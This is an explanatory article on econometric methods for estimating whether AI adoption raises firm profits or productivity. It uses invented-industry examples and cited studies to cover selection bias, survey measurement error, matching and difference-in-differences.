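# How to tell whether AI makes firms more profitable or profitable firms adopt AI

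## What the return to AI means and why adopters look profitable anyway

The return to AI is the change in a firm's profit, productivity or sales caused by its use of artificial intelligence. Where the outcome is profit, the return is net of what the AI costs. Investors want this number to price shares, managers to set budgets and economists to forecast growth. Most of them start by comparing adopters (the firms that a given study counts as using AI) with all other firms.

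Firms that adopt AI are often more profitable than firms that don't. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the large American companies in the S&P 500 stock index from 2016 to 2025. Technology firms with AI deep in their business kept 17.4% of revenue as net profit on average, while those with little or no AI kept 14.4%. Some of the adopters would probably have been more profitable even without AI, so the 3-point difference doesn't measure AI's effect on profit. The averages also pool ten years in which technology firms moved quickly from the low-AI group to the high-AI group, so part of the comparison is between recent years and older ones.

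### Sales, productivity, profit and market value

A headline about AI "paying off" may refer to any of four outcomes, and they don't have to move together.

Sales are simply revenue. Productivity is output relative to inputs, and economists measure it in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per worker. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the output that the measured amounts of labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. With only two inputs, a common formula is

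ln(TFP) = ln(output) − a × ln(capital) − (1 − a) × ln(labour)

where a is the weight of capital in production. A firm that replaces ten clerks with a rack of servers and produces as much as before has raised its output per worker. Its TFP has risen only if the weighted total of its inputs has fallen.

Profit is what remains of revenue after costs, and the profit margin is profit as a share of revenue. Market value is what investors will pay for the whole firm. Researchers often divide it by the value of the firm's assets, a ratio called Tobin's q. Because market value depends on what investors expect, it is the easiest of the four measures to change without any AI. Yu and colleagues mention the sneaker company Allbirds, whose share price rose by over 600% after it announced a rebrand as "NewBird AI".

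Suppose a firm has revenue of $50 million and profit of $6 million. AI helps it increase sales by 10%, but the software and extra staff cost as much as the new revenue brings in. Profit stays at $6 million, and the margin falls from 12% to 10.9%. Whether AI looks like a success for this firm depends on whether the return is measured by sales, profit or margin.

The S&P 500 study shows the same divergence in real data. Yu and colleagues had a language model read the passages about AI in each firm's annual report and score the firm from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). They then compared each firm with its own earlier years and with other firms in the same year. Technology firms that reached a score of 5 had margins about 5 percentage points higher and a higher Tobin's q, but no higher revenue per employee. Outside technology, the estimated margin gain was 12.6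 points, again with no gain in revenue per employee. The 12.6-point estimate is questionable because only 19 non-technology firms had reached the top score. Without the comparison to each firm's own past, their margins were about 3 points below those of firms with no AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures productivity and profit separately in manufacturing, using productivity for the value a business creates and profit for the value it captures. In 2021, plants with one standard deviation more AI use had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower than otherwise similar plants, but no clear difference in profit.

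### An industry where the answer is known

To claim that AI caused a change in any of these outcomes is to compare a firm that adopted AI with the same firm as it would have been without AI. Economists call that unobserved alternative the counterfactual. Researchers can't observe it for a real firm, but they can in a simulation. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes a simulation that generates each artificial firm's results both with and without AI, under the same random events, so researchers can check a method's estimate against the true effect.

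A much smaller invented industry illustrates the problem. It has 1,000 firms of equal size, and 400 of them adopt AI. AI adds 1 percentage point to the adopters' profit margin after its cost, and the adopters take no business from the other 600 firms.

| | Firms | Margin without AI | Margin in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 400 | 12% (nobody sees this) | 13% |
| Other firms | 600 | 8% | 8% |

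An analyst with the industry's accounts sees 13% and 8%, a gap of 5 points. The gap always splits into two parts:

observed gap = effect on adopters + selection bias

(13% − 8%) = (13% − 12%) + (12% − 8%)

5 points = 1 point + 4 points

The effect on adopters, which textbooks call the average treatment effect on the treated, is the average difference between what the adopting firms earned and what they would have earned without AI. Because it is an average, some of the 400 may have gained 4 points while others lost money. Selection bias is the part of the gap that would exist even if no firm had AI. The identity requires no assumption about how firms behave, because it only adds and subtracts the unseen 12%. The difficulty is finding a believable estimate of that number, either from changes over time at comparison firms (difference-in-differences) or from something that affects profit only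 by shifting adoption (an instrument).

AI raised this industry's average margin from 9.6% to 10%. An analyst who credited AI with the full 5 points at 400 of the 1,000 firms would claim a rise of 2 points, five times the actual increase. The same analyst might promise the other 600 firms a margin of 13%, when they would get 9% if AI did as much for them as for the adopters. Even 9% may be too high. Lee (2026) points out in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effect on work, that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, so the firms that held back may have less to gain.

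### How adopters come to be more profitable

The simplest explanation for the 4 points of selection bias is that profitable firms have more money to spend on AI. AI costs a lot before it earns anything, and a firm with a 12% margin has more to spend than a firm of the same size with 8%. Profit then leads to AI instead of the other way round, which economists call reverse causation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the top AI score in the S&P 500 study for every year from 2016, but its search advertising was very profitable long before that. Yu and colleagues note that firms that perform well find it easier to raise capital and can therefore afford AI. They also found that the link between AI and Tobin's q shrank a great deal once they compared each firm with its own past, which they read as a hint that highly valued firms are likelier to adopt. Large companies are probably likelier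 to adopt too, since they can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more revenue and survive a few failed projects.

Good management can make AI adopters look more profitable even if neither AI nor profit causes the other. A well-run firm may earn more and also adopt AI sooner. If the analyst has no measure of management, it is an omitted cause, and the estimated effect of AI includes management's effect on profit.

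*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence on which firms adopt AI. It matches British firms' answers to a 2020 survey about management (how a firm sets targets, tracks performance and promotes staff) with the same firms' use of AI in 2023. Firms in the top tenth for management adopted AI at a rate roughly 10 percentage points higher than firms in the bottom tenth. Earlier research cited in the paper links the same kind of management score to higher profitability.

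The firms that used AI in 2023 had also been more productive in 2020, at £268,800 per worker compared with £193,500 for the other firms. But productivity varied so widely among the AI users, with a standard deviation of about £1.6 million, that chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The survey also did not ask about AI until 2023, so some of these firms may already have been using it in 2020.

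In the British data, the management score predicted the use of AI and, less strongly, of cloud computing, but not of robots or specialised software. Coyle and colleagues take this as a sign that the score measures something more specific than general quality. It also means that analysts estimating the return to AI can't rely on controls for a firm's other technology to account for its management.

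Firms may also adopt AI because they expect to grow, which is harder to detect. Suppose a parcel carrier signs a contract in March to deliver for a large online shop from the following January. It knows that volume will jump, so it installs AI route planning over the summer. Next year's profit rises, mostly because of the contract. But the accounts show AI adoption before the rise in profit, as they would if AI had caused it. Lee lists shifting demand, labour shortages and wage growth among the conditions that can drive investment in AI.

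Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Technology Adoption*, traced employment back to 1978 at the workplaces of American firms that reported using AI, robots and other advanced technologies in 2016–2018. The workplaces of AI and robot users were larger, and growing faster, decades before either technology spread. Among workplaces that opened between 1977 and 1984, those of robot-using firms started out 24.3% larger than the others. Their lead in yearly growth fell from 0.8% in 1978–1998 to 0.4% in 1999–2018, when robots became common.

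These numbers measure jobs, and automation can cut jobs while raising profit, so they don't imply that the return in profit is small. They do show that adopters already differed from other firms before the technology arrived.

### When selection hides a return

Selection bias can also be negative. A firm whose margins are shrinking has a strong reason to look for savings, and may adopt AI to get them. If the 400 adopters in the invented industry were instead struggling firms that would have earned 6% without AI, they would earn 7% with it, while the others would still earn 8%. The observed gap would be −1 point, the sum of an effect of +1 and a selection bias of −2, so AI would appear to reduce profitability even though it helped every adopter.

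Some evidence supports this route. The 2023 article *New technologies, automation and productivity across US firms*, published by CEPR (a network of economists based in Europe), reports that firms facing higher labour costs were more likely to adopt advanced technologies for automation. In the S&P 500 study, two companies noticeably changed one result. Align Technology, which makes dental aligners, and Paycom, which sells payroll software, both lost much of their market value after 2022 while deepening their use of AI. Align faced weak demand for non-essential dental work, and Paycom's customer growth slowed. With the two included, deep AI use outside the technology sector was associated with a Tobin's q about a fifth lower. Without them it was about an eighth lower, and the statistical evidence for any difference became weak. The study doesn't establish that either company turned to AI *because*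 it was in trouble, but their effect on the result would be the same if the timing was a coincidence.

Whether the bias raises or lowers an estimate can depend on what the analyst has already held constant. In the manufacturing data, plants with more AI appeared to produce more value, until McElheran and colleagues accounted for size and industry and the link could no longer be distinguished from chance. That fits the usual story of large, strong firms adopting first. But among plants alike in size, industry and much else, those with higher productivity in 2019 or faster growth from 2019 to 2021 were no more likely to use AI in 2021, and on some measures less likely. So it isn't safe to assume every estimate is too high and mark it down by a standard amount.

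### What more firms and a one-year lag can fix

A larger sample does not fix this problem. Suppose that margins within each group of the invented industry vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and treat the 1,000 firms as a sample from a bigger population. The 95% confidence interval around the 5-point gap then runs from about 3.7 to 6.3. With 300,000 firms, it would run from 4.93 to 5.07. The estimate would be much more precise but still 4 points from the true effect, because adding firms reduces random error without removing the underlying difference between the two kinds of firm.

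Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, used a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms. The survey showed which firms had adopted AI and that adopters tended to be large, but not why. Their evidence that selection was the reason came a year later, from the employment histories going back to 1978.

A more promising fix is to compare this year's profit with last year's AI use, since this year's profit cannot have paid for something the firm bought a year ago. Yu and colleagues write down such an equation as a check on their main one, but claim only that it rules out "the most direct form of reverse causality". It does not rule out cases like the parcel carrier, which adopted AI ahead of profits it already expected. Their tables report the main equation and a version that also allows for shocks to each sector in each year, but not the lagged equation.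 They describe all their estimates as correlations.

The other weakness they name is that good fortune lasts. Suppose the true return to AI is 1 point, the adopters' whole 4-point advantage came from a lucky year that also paid for their AI, and 80% of such an advantage survives into the next year. Lagging adoption by one year would then leave 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points of bias, and the analyst would report a return of 4.2 points instead of 5. Even a five-year lag would leave about 1.3 points of bias, more than the true return. If the advantage comes from management that is permanently better, the full 4 points remain however long the lag.

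## Deciding which firms count as adopters

Every calculation so far has assumed that the analyst knows which 400 firms use AI. In practice, analysts rely on survey answers or on indirect evidence such as job ads and payments. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that published adoption rates differ by more than a factor of ten, and attributes this to when the surveys were run, how the questions were worded and who was asked.

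### How the question changes the answer

Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). A furniture shop that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services and 17% used it in any business function.

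The wording of survey questions even affected whether the United States or Europe appeared to be ahead in AI adoption. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, a 2026 St. Louis Fed post by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, notes that workers report more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms showed the reverse. The main European survey covered uses such as marketing, which the American question left out. The American rate rose when the Census Bureau changed its question, so in a study that spans the change, some firms could look like new adopters only because the wording changed.

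The adoption rate also depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI in the Census data, while about 41% of workers in a household survey used generative AI for their jobs. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that 78% of American firms used AI. They counted a firm as an adopter if its executive ticked any item on a list that included text generation, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and they gave large employers more weight. If nine firms with 10 workers each don't use AI and a tenth firm with 410 workers does, the adoption rate is 10% by firm but 82% by employment.

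The figure is higher still in McKinsey's 2026 survey, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), where nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. By this measure, a bank with 50,000 employees would count as an adopter even if only its marketing department regularly used a chatbot.

The definition matters even within a single survey. In 2021, McElheran and colleagues helped the Census Bureau ask manufacturing plants about AI in two ways. Some questions named technologies, such as machine vision. Others named business functions, such as sales forecasting, because a manager may know that the forecasting software uses AI without knowing the technique. About 13% of plants used AI if only the technologies count, and about 23% if the functions count too. An analyst who counts only the technologies therefore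 misclassifies a tenth of all plants, which make up about one in nine of the supposed non-adopters.

Even firms correctly counted as adopters may use AI very differently. Castellacci describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half. A competitor could buy the same assistant and barely use it, and most studies would count both firms as adopters without distinguishing between them. Of the 44 studies Castellacci reviewed, only four record what firms use AI for.

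### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose a survey of the invented industry makes two kinds of error. Of the 400 adopters, 100 say they don't use AI, and of the 600 other firms, 100 say they do. The survey still gives an adoption rate of 40%, which is exactly right. But if the errors are random, the 400 firms that answered yes have an average margin of

(300 × 13% + 100 × 8%) / 400 = 11.75%

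and the 600 that answered no have an average margin of

(100 × 13% + 500 × 8%) / 600 = 8.83%.

The gap falls from 5 points to 2.9. Economists call this attenuation, and its size depends on how many firms in each group have the right label:

measured gap = true gap × (correct share of "yes" + correct share of "no" − 1)

2.9 = 5 × (0.75 + 0.83 − 1)

The measured gap is now closer to the true return of 1 point, but only by accident. The errors shrink both the effect of AI and the selection bias to about 58% of their true size. An analyst who then removed all of the selection bias would report a return of 0.58 points instead of 1.

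Errors do more damage when the analyst studies changes over time. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 firms adopt AI between two surveys, and each survey mislabels a random 5% of firms. About 91 of the other 960 firms will then appear to have started or stopped using AI when they haven't, which is more than twice the number that actually adopted it.

Errors that aren't random can raise or lower the estimate. In every case in the table below, 100 typical adopters answer no, but which firms wrongly answer yes changes from case to case.

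| The 100 firms that wrongly answer yes | Margin of "yes" firms | Margin of "no" firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical non-adopters (margin 8%) | 11.75% | 8.83% | 2.9 points |
| Highly profitable non-adopters (14%) | 13.25% | 7.83% | 5.4 points |
| Struggling non-adopters (2%) | 10.25% | 9.83% | 0.4 points |

Firms have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI, as the jump in Allbirds' share price after its AI rebrand suggests. Counting these firms as adopters overstates AI's benefit if most of them are confident, profitable companies, and understates it if most are companies in trouble trying to attract investors. The problem is most serious when the outcome is market value, because announcing AI use can itself raise a firm's share price.

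Firms can also be wrongly counted as non-adopters when employees use AI without telling their managers, which researchers call "shadow AI". McElheran and colleagues explain that this makes adoption look rarer and differences in productivity harder to find, since AI also affects some of the supposed non-adopters. They consider the risk lower for the industrial systems they studied than for chatbots. Although 35% to 40% of American workers said they used AI at work when only 5% to 7% of firms did, Bick and colleagues attribute most of that difference to measurement rather than hidden use.

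### Job ads, résumés, software and payments

Researchers who distrust surveys can look for other evidence that firms leave when they adopt AI. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions, because some track the invention of AI, others track its use, and some reflect investors' perceptions more than real activity.

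Job ads are one such trace. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) treats mentions of generative AI in American job ads as a sign that those jobs involve using it. Across industries, this measure corresponds closely to what companies say about AI on calls with investors. But it misses firms that buy AI tools for their existing staff and firms that aren't hiring. Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, found that 1% of hiring firms posted almost 90% of AI-related job ads in 2025. Firms that use AI but never advertise for AI skills end up in the comparison group, which pulls the estimate towards zero. But firms also advertise more when they are growing, so if the outcome is sales growth, a measure that depends on hiring may pick out firms that were expanding anyway.

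*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues) measured AI investment from employees' résumés. This method identifies firms that employ AI specialists but misses firms that rent their AI, which are much more common. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American firm with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. Most AI spending by such firms goes on subscriptions, services and training. Estimates from résumés may therefore overstate the return for a small firm with a few chatbot subscriptions and no specialists.

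Inventories of installed software can show that a firm has bought a particular program, but they miss chatbots that employees open in a web browser and AI features that updates add to older software. They also include licences that nobody uses. These errors pull the estimated effect of AI on profitability towards zero, unless they are concentrated among unusually strong or weak firms.

Payments are harder to exaggerate. Ramp, which handles business spending, has data on more than 50,000 American businesses. It counts a client as an adopter if the client paid anything for an AI product or service during the period. Firms that use free tools, or AI that comes with software they already pay for, look like non-adopters. A firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI, which again makes the average effect look small.

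Yu and colleagues checked the AI scores they took from annual reports against both Ramp's data and the Census survey. Across industries, the correlation between their scores and the Census answers was 0.76. This is good evidence that they identified the right industries, but it is little evidence about whether they identified the right firms within each industry, which most estimates of the return depend on.

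### Listening to earnings calls

Listed companies hold regular calls with investors to discuss their results. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched 340,361 transcripts of these calls for AI terms, then had a language model judge whether each passage showed the company itself using or investing in AI. A freight company's statement that it had deployed AI models to improve its routes counted, but the remark "AI is top of mind for everyone today" and a greeting from a company called SES AI did not.

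The model correctly classified 87.2% of the 500 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand. Most of its mistakes came when its reported confidence was moderate. To filter out passing remarks, Rice and Guerrini counted a firm as an adopter only after two AI-positive quarters in a row, which gave them 2,756 adopters.

Misclassification may also have affected Rice and Guerrini's estimates. Under their normal rule, revenue growth after adoption was about 2.0 percentage points lower than at similar firms. When they accepted only passages on which the model was at least 90% confident, the difference doubled to 4.0 points, and the corresponding fall in employment growth went from 1.4 to 2.7 points. They interpret this as a sign that labelling errors were hiding part of the effect. But the stricter rule also cut the number of matched adopters from 1,296 to 633, and the remaining firms may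 have used AI more heavily or differed in other ways. The estimate for revenue per employee did not grow steadily as the rule became stricter.

Earnings calls leave out private companies. They also miss listed companies that use AI without discussing it, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Managers also choose what to tell investors, so the estimate will be too high if they talk about AI mainly when business is good, and too low if they bring it up to distract from poor results.

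### Who buys ChatGPT Enterprise

Usage logs don't depend on what managers choose to report. For *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, which gave them unusually detailed data. They compared a sample of American public companies that had bought the product with 11,784 that had not.

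| Median public company, 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |

In data from before adoption, companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to buy the product, even after accounting for size and industry. Companies that had spent more per employee on research by 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, were also more likely to buy it. These real data show the same selection problem as the invented industry.

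The heaviest users also had higher revenue and market value per employee than light users, which could again be due to selection. Chatterji and colleagues tested whether earlier revenue per employee predicted heavier use among adopters, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell.

The comparison group has a weakness too, because it can include firms that use AI. A company counts as a non-adopter even if it gives all its staff a rival's chatbot or its employees use personal ChatGPT accounts. The researchers removed known customers of OpenAI's other products, but they couldn't see purchases from competitors. They warn that this may make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) describes a related problem in research on occupations. Each AI provider's logs cover a different population, and adding more workers to the analysis does not remove the resulting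 bias.

A yes-or-no label also hides changes in use. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated for organisations that had already bought it grew about fourfold. An analyst who recorded only the purchase date would miss this growth.

### Asking executives for the return

A simpler approach is to ask executives what AI has done for their firms. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with Macquarie University in Australia and with central banks in the other three countries. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers.

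The executives estimated how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years, choosing from five answers. The researchers counted a small effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one (over 5%) as 7.5%, using negative values for losses. On average, 89% of firms reported no effect. The mean gain was 0.29% across all firms, or about 2.6% among firms that reported any effect.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.3%. But 60% of all firms expected no effect. The overall average depends heavily on the 12% that expected a gain of more than 5%, and on counting each of their answers as 7.5%. If those firms actually expected 15%, the average would be about 2.3% instead of 1.4%.

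Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 American executives at almost the same time, but their results sound more optimistic. An earlier version of their paper reported that executives credited AI with a 1.8% rise in output per worker in 2025 and expected another 3.0% in 2026.

The difference in time period can't explain this. A three-year gain should normally be at least as large as the gain in its final year. The wording of the question probably matters more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, which an executive might take to include faster or better work that hasn't yet brought in money. Baslandze and colleagues also asked separately about AI's effects on revenue and employment, which allowed them to calculate

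implied productivity gain = revenue gain from AI − employment gain from AI

By this measure the gain in 2025 was only 0.6%, a third of what the executives reported directly. For 2026 it was 1.8%.

That brings the two surveys much closer, though 0.6% in one year is still more than 0.29% in three. The answer scales may account for some of the remaining gap. Baslandze and colleagues counted their top answer, "more than 10%", as 15%, so a firm with a 12% gain would be recorded as 15% in their survey and 7.5% in the other. The samples also differ. The headlines are also based on different numbers, since the median firm in the American survey reported no productivity gain for 2025 either.

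Baslandze and colleagues think the gains executives reported directly exceed the implied gains because revenue takes time to catch up. They note that the gains reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows that their beliefs are consistent, not that the extra revenue will arrive. The executives may also have overestimated AI's effect, as software developers in one experiment misjudged how it affected their speed.

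According to the March version of the paper, asking directly about AI helps isolate its effect from everything else that changed. But this doesn't solve the problem, because executives can't observe what would have happened without AI either. The parcel carrier's manager, for example, could sincerely credit route planning for profits that came mostly from the new delivery contract.

An answer of "no effect" is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sales per employee change from year to year for many reasons, so few executives could detect a 0.5% contribution from AI. That 89% reported no effect is good evidence that large, obvious gains were rare by the end of 2025, but it doesn't establish that the average effect was zero.

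Yotzov and colleagues support their forecasts by showing that executives in their surveys have predicted their own firms' sales and employment fairly well. Those predictions could be checked because each firm eventually learned its actual sales, but executives get no such feedback on their estimates of the return from AI. The answers also depend on who is asked. American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years, while American employees who answered the same questions expected it to add 0.5%.

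## Comparing adopters with similar firms before and after adoption

An analyst with a reliable list of the 400 adopters still has to estimate the 12% margin they would have earned without AI. The usual method is to find other firms that resembled the adopters before adoption, follow both groups past the adoption date, and assume that without AI the adopters would have changed as the other firms did.

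### Matching on what firms had before adoption

Matching pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that looked the same before adoption. A regression with control variables makes a similar comparison by estimating how margins vary with size, industry and other characteristics, then adjusting for differences in those characteristics.

Suppose the invented industry contains well-run firms, which earn 14% without AI, and ordinary firms, which earn 6%.

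| | Adopters | Other firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 300 firms, 15% | 150 firms, 14% | 1 point |
| Ordinary firms | 100 firms, 7% | 450 firms, 6% | 1 point |
| All firms | 400 firms, 13% | 600 firms, 8% | 5 points |

Comparing adopters with non-adopters that have similar management recovers the true return of 1 point. But this works only because management is the sole other difference between the groups and the analyst can measure it. Matching firms on something unrelated to management would leave the gap at 5 points.

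Past profit alone is a poor basis for matching firms. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found that adoption among Danish firms depended more on their capacities than on their performance. Size, digital infrastructure and workforce education were strong predictors.

Even a long list of firm characteristics may explain little about which firms adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official pay records. Characteristics such as firm age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation within occupations in whether employers encouraged the use of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that many otherwise comparable firms chose differently. That helps matching if the choices were close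 to random, but the characteristics could explain just as little if the choices depended on something the records leave out, such as the quality of management.

The characteristics used to match firms must also date from before adoption. Suppose the 1-point gain in profitability from AI comes from needing fewer support staff. An analyst who matches adopters, after adoption, with non-adopters that have equally few support staff will find no gain, because the comparison holds constant what AI changed. These non-adopters are probably unusual firms too, which adds a new bias.

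Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) describes a study comparing employment at firms with and without AI, accounting for changes in investment, turnover and profitability. If AI raised a firm's turnover and the firm hired people to handle the extra business, holding turnover constant would hide those jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided this problem by measuring workers' characteristics in 2022. They also left workers' task mix out of their main comparison of what people gain from chatbots, because chatbots had already given many users new tasks.

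### Subtracting the other firms' change

Matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences between firms, but following the same firms over time removes some of them. Suppose the analyst also has the invented industry's accounts from the year before adoption.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 11.5% | 13% | +1.5 points |
| Other firms | 7.5% | 8% | +0.5 points |
| Gap | 4 points | 5 points | +1 point |

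The adopters' 1.5-point rise in margins doesn't reflect any permanent advantage, such as a good location, because the advantage is there in both years. It does include the effect of anything that improved margins across the industry, such as cheaper materials. Difference-in-differences removes that effect by subtracting the other firms' 0.5-point rise, which leaves the true return of 1 point.

With many firms and years, researchers usually estimate

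margin of firm i in year t = firm effect + year effect + b × (1 if firm i uses AI in year t, otherwise 0) + error

The firm effect, or fixed effect, accounts for everything permanent about a firm, and the year effect for everything that affects all firms equally. With two years and one adoption date, b equals the 1 point in the table. It still includes the effect of anything else that changed only for the adopters, such as a new chief executive who bought AI and also renegotiated the firm's leases.

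In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and about 4% more if it did not. But they already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, the two groups' earnings grew at nearly the same rate, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years later.

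The estimated return to AI can depend on whether changes in margins are measured in percentage points or as percentages. In the invented industry, the other firms' margins rose by 0.5 points, or 6.7%. If the adopters' margins would also have risen by 6.7% without AI, they would have reached 12.3%, and the return would be 0.7 points instead of 1. The accounts can't show whether the adopters' margins would have risen by 0.5 points or by 6.7%.

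Combining matching with difference-in-differences can also make the estimate worse when the analyst matches firms on the outcome, in this case profit margin. Few ordinary non-adopters earn 11.5%, and some of those that do are having a lucky year. If half of their 4-point lead over other non-adopters is luck that then disappears, their margin falls from 11.5% to 10%, even with the industry-wide gain of 0.5 points. The adopters' margin rises by 1.5 points while their matches' margin falls by 1.5, so the estimated return is 3 points. Matching on several years of margins reduces this error, because luck rarely lasts that long.

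### When adopters were already pulling ahead

Difference-in-differences assumes that without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this parallel trends. Suppose instead that the adopters' margins were already improving by an extra 0.4 points a year. They would have gone from 11.5% to 12.4% without AI, and they reach 13.4% with it. The estimate is now

(13.4 − 11.5) − (8 − 7.5) = 1.4 points

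although AI still adds only 1 point.

An analyst with older accounts can check whether the adopters were already pulling ahead. If they went from 10.6% to 11.5% in the year before adoption while the others went from 7% to 7.5%, their extra gain of 0.4 points is a pre-trend. Subtracting it from 1.4 gives the right answer, 1 point, provided the adopters would have kept pulling ahead at the same rate without AI. If their extra gains were about to end anyway, the ordinary estimate would already have been 1 point, and subtracting the pre-trend would wrongly reduce it to 0.6.

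Nobody knows how adopters' profitability would have changed without AI, so some researchers report a range of estimates. They assume that, without AI, adopters and similar firms would have diverged in any year after adoption by at most M times the most they diverged in any year before it. If the estimated return is 1.4 points and the largest earlier divergence was 0.4, setting M at 1 gives a return between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Setting it at 2 gives 0.6 to 2.2, and the range reaches zero only when M is 3.5. A reader who doubts the result can then see how far the trends would have to diverge to overturn it. The range widens with each further year because the divergences can add up, and including random error widens it more.

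Another version assumes that the old trend continued but allows it to change somewhat. If the adopters' extra gain could have moved from 0.4 points to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, the return is between 0.8 and 1.2 points.

Many studies test for a pre-trend and proceed if they don't find a statistically significant one. This is weak reassurance, partly because the test often has too little data to detect a pre-trend. If the standard error on the pre-trend is 0.3 points, the test will miss a real gap of 0.4 points about three times in four. The test can also err in the other direction. In the simulation in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, a common version rejected parallel trends too often.

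A more serious problem is that even a perfect pre-trend test covers only the years before adoption. A parcel carrier that adopted AI ahead of a new contract may previously have had the same flat volumes as its competitors, so it would pass the test however many years of data were used. A difference-in-differences estimate would then count the contract's effect on profit as an effect of AI.

### Firms that adopt at different times

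In real industries, firms adopt in different years, and the standard regression then compares some late adopters with firms that have already adopted. Suppose 200 of the adopters start in 2024 and 200 in 2025, and that this time the return grows from 1 point in a firm's first year to 3 points in its second. Between 2024 and 2025, the late adopters gain 1 point from AI and the early adopters gain another 2. Using the early adopters as the comparison group gives an estimated effect of 1 − 2 = −1 point, even though AI helped both groups. The regression averages estimates like this one with sounder ones.

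Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group of firms that adopted at the same time only with firms that have not yet adopted, then averaging the estimated effects across groups. The comparison group shrinks as more firms adopt, so results for late in the period depend on a few firms that went unusually long without adopting.

### Ramp and Revelio: adopters hire more

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) applies one of these newer methods to 21,559 American firms. It combines Ramp's payment records with monthly headcounts that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, builds from public online profiles. Each researcher works for Ramp or Revelio Labs. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

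The study split the 5,633 adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. The 1,664 heavy spenders averaged about $34 per employee per month, and the other 3,969 averaged about $3. The adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI. In the year before adoption, the median heavy spender grew by 8.9% and the median lighter spender by 5.4%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted.

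| Estimated effect on headcount | Lighter spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with firms that never adopted | +6.5% | +12.6% |
| Earlier months with a significant gap | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Compared with firms that adopted later | −0.6% | +10.2% |
| Earlier months with a significant gap | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Kharazian and colleagues prefer the comparison with later adopters, which had been on a more similar path. In that comparison, the clear gain for lighter spenders disappears. Most of the gain for heavy spenders remains, but the groups already differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months before adoption, and chance alone would produce about one such month in 20. The number of managers at heavy spenders rose by about 7%, and total headcount at those in the information sector rose by 13%, with no sign of such earlier differences in either case. In the other sectors, the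 estimates for heavy spenders could not be distinguished from zero.

The 10.2% is an average over the adoption month and the following two years. The estimated effect starts near zero and reaches about 32% after 18 months and 57% after 24. Those later figures come from very few comparisons. The data end in February 2026, so a two-year result requires comparing a firm that adopted by November 2023 with one that adopted more than two years later, but by December 2025.

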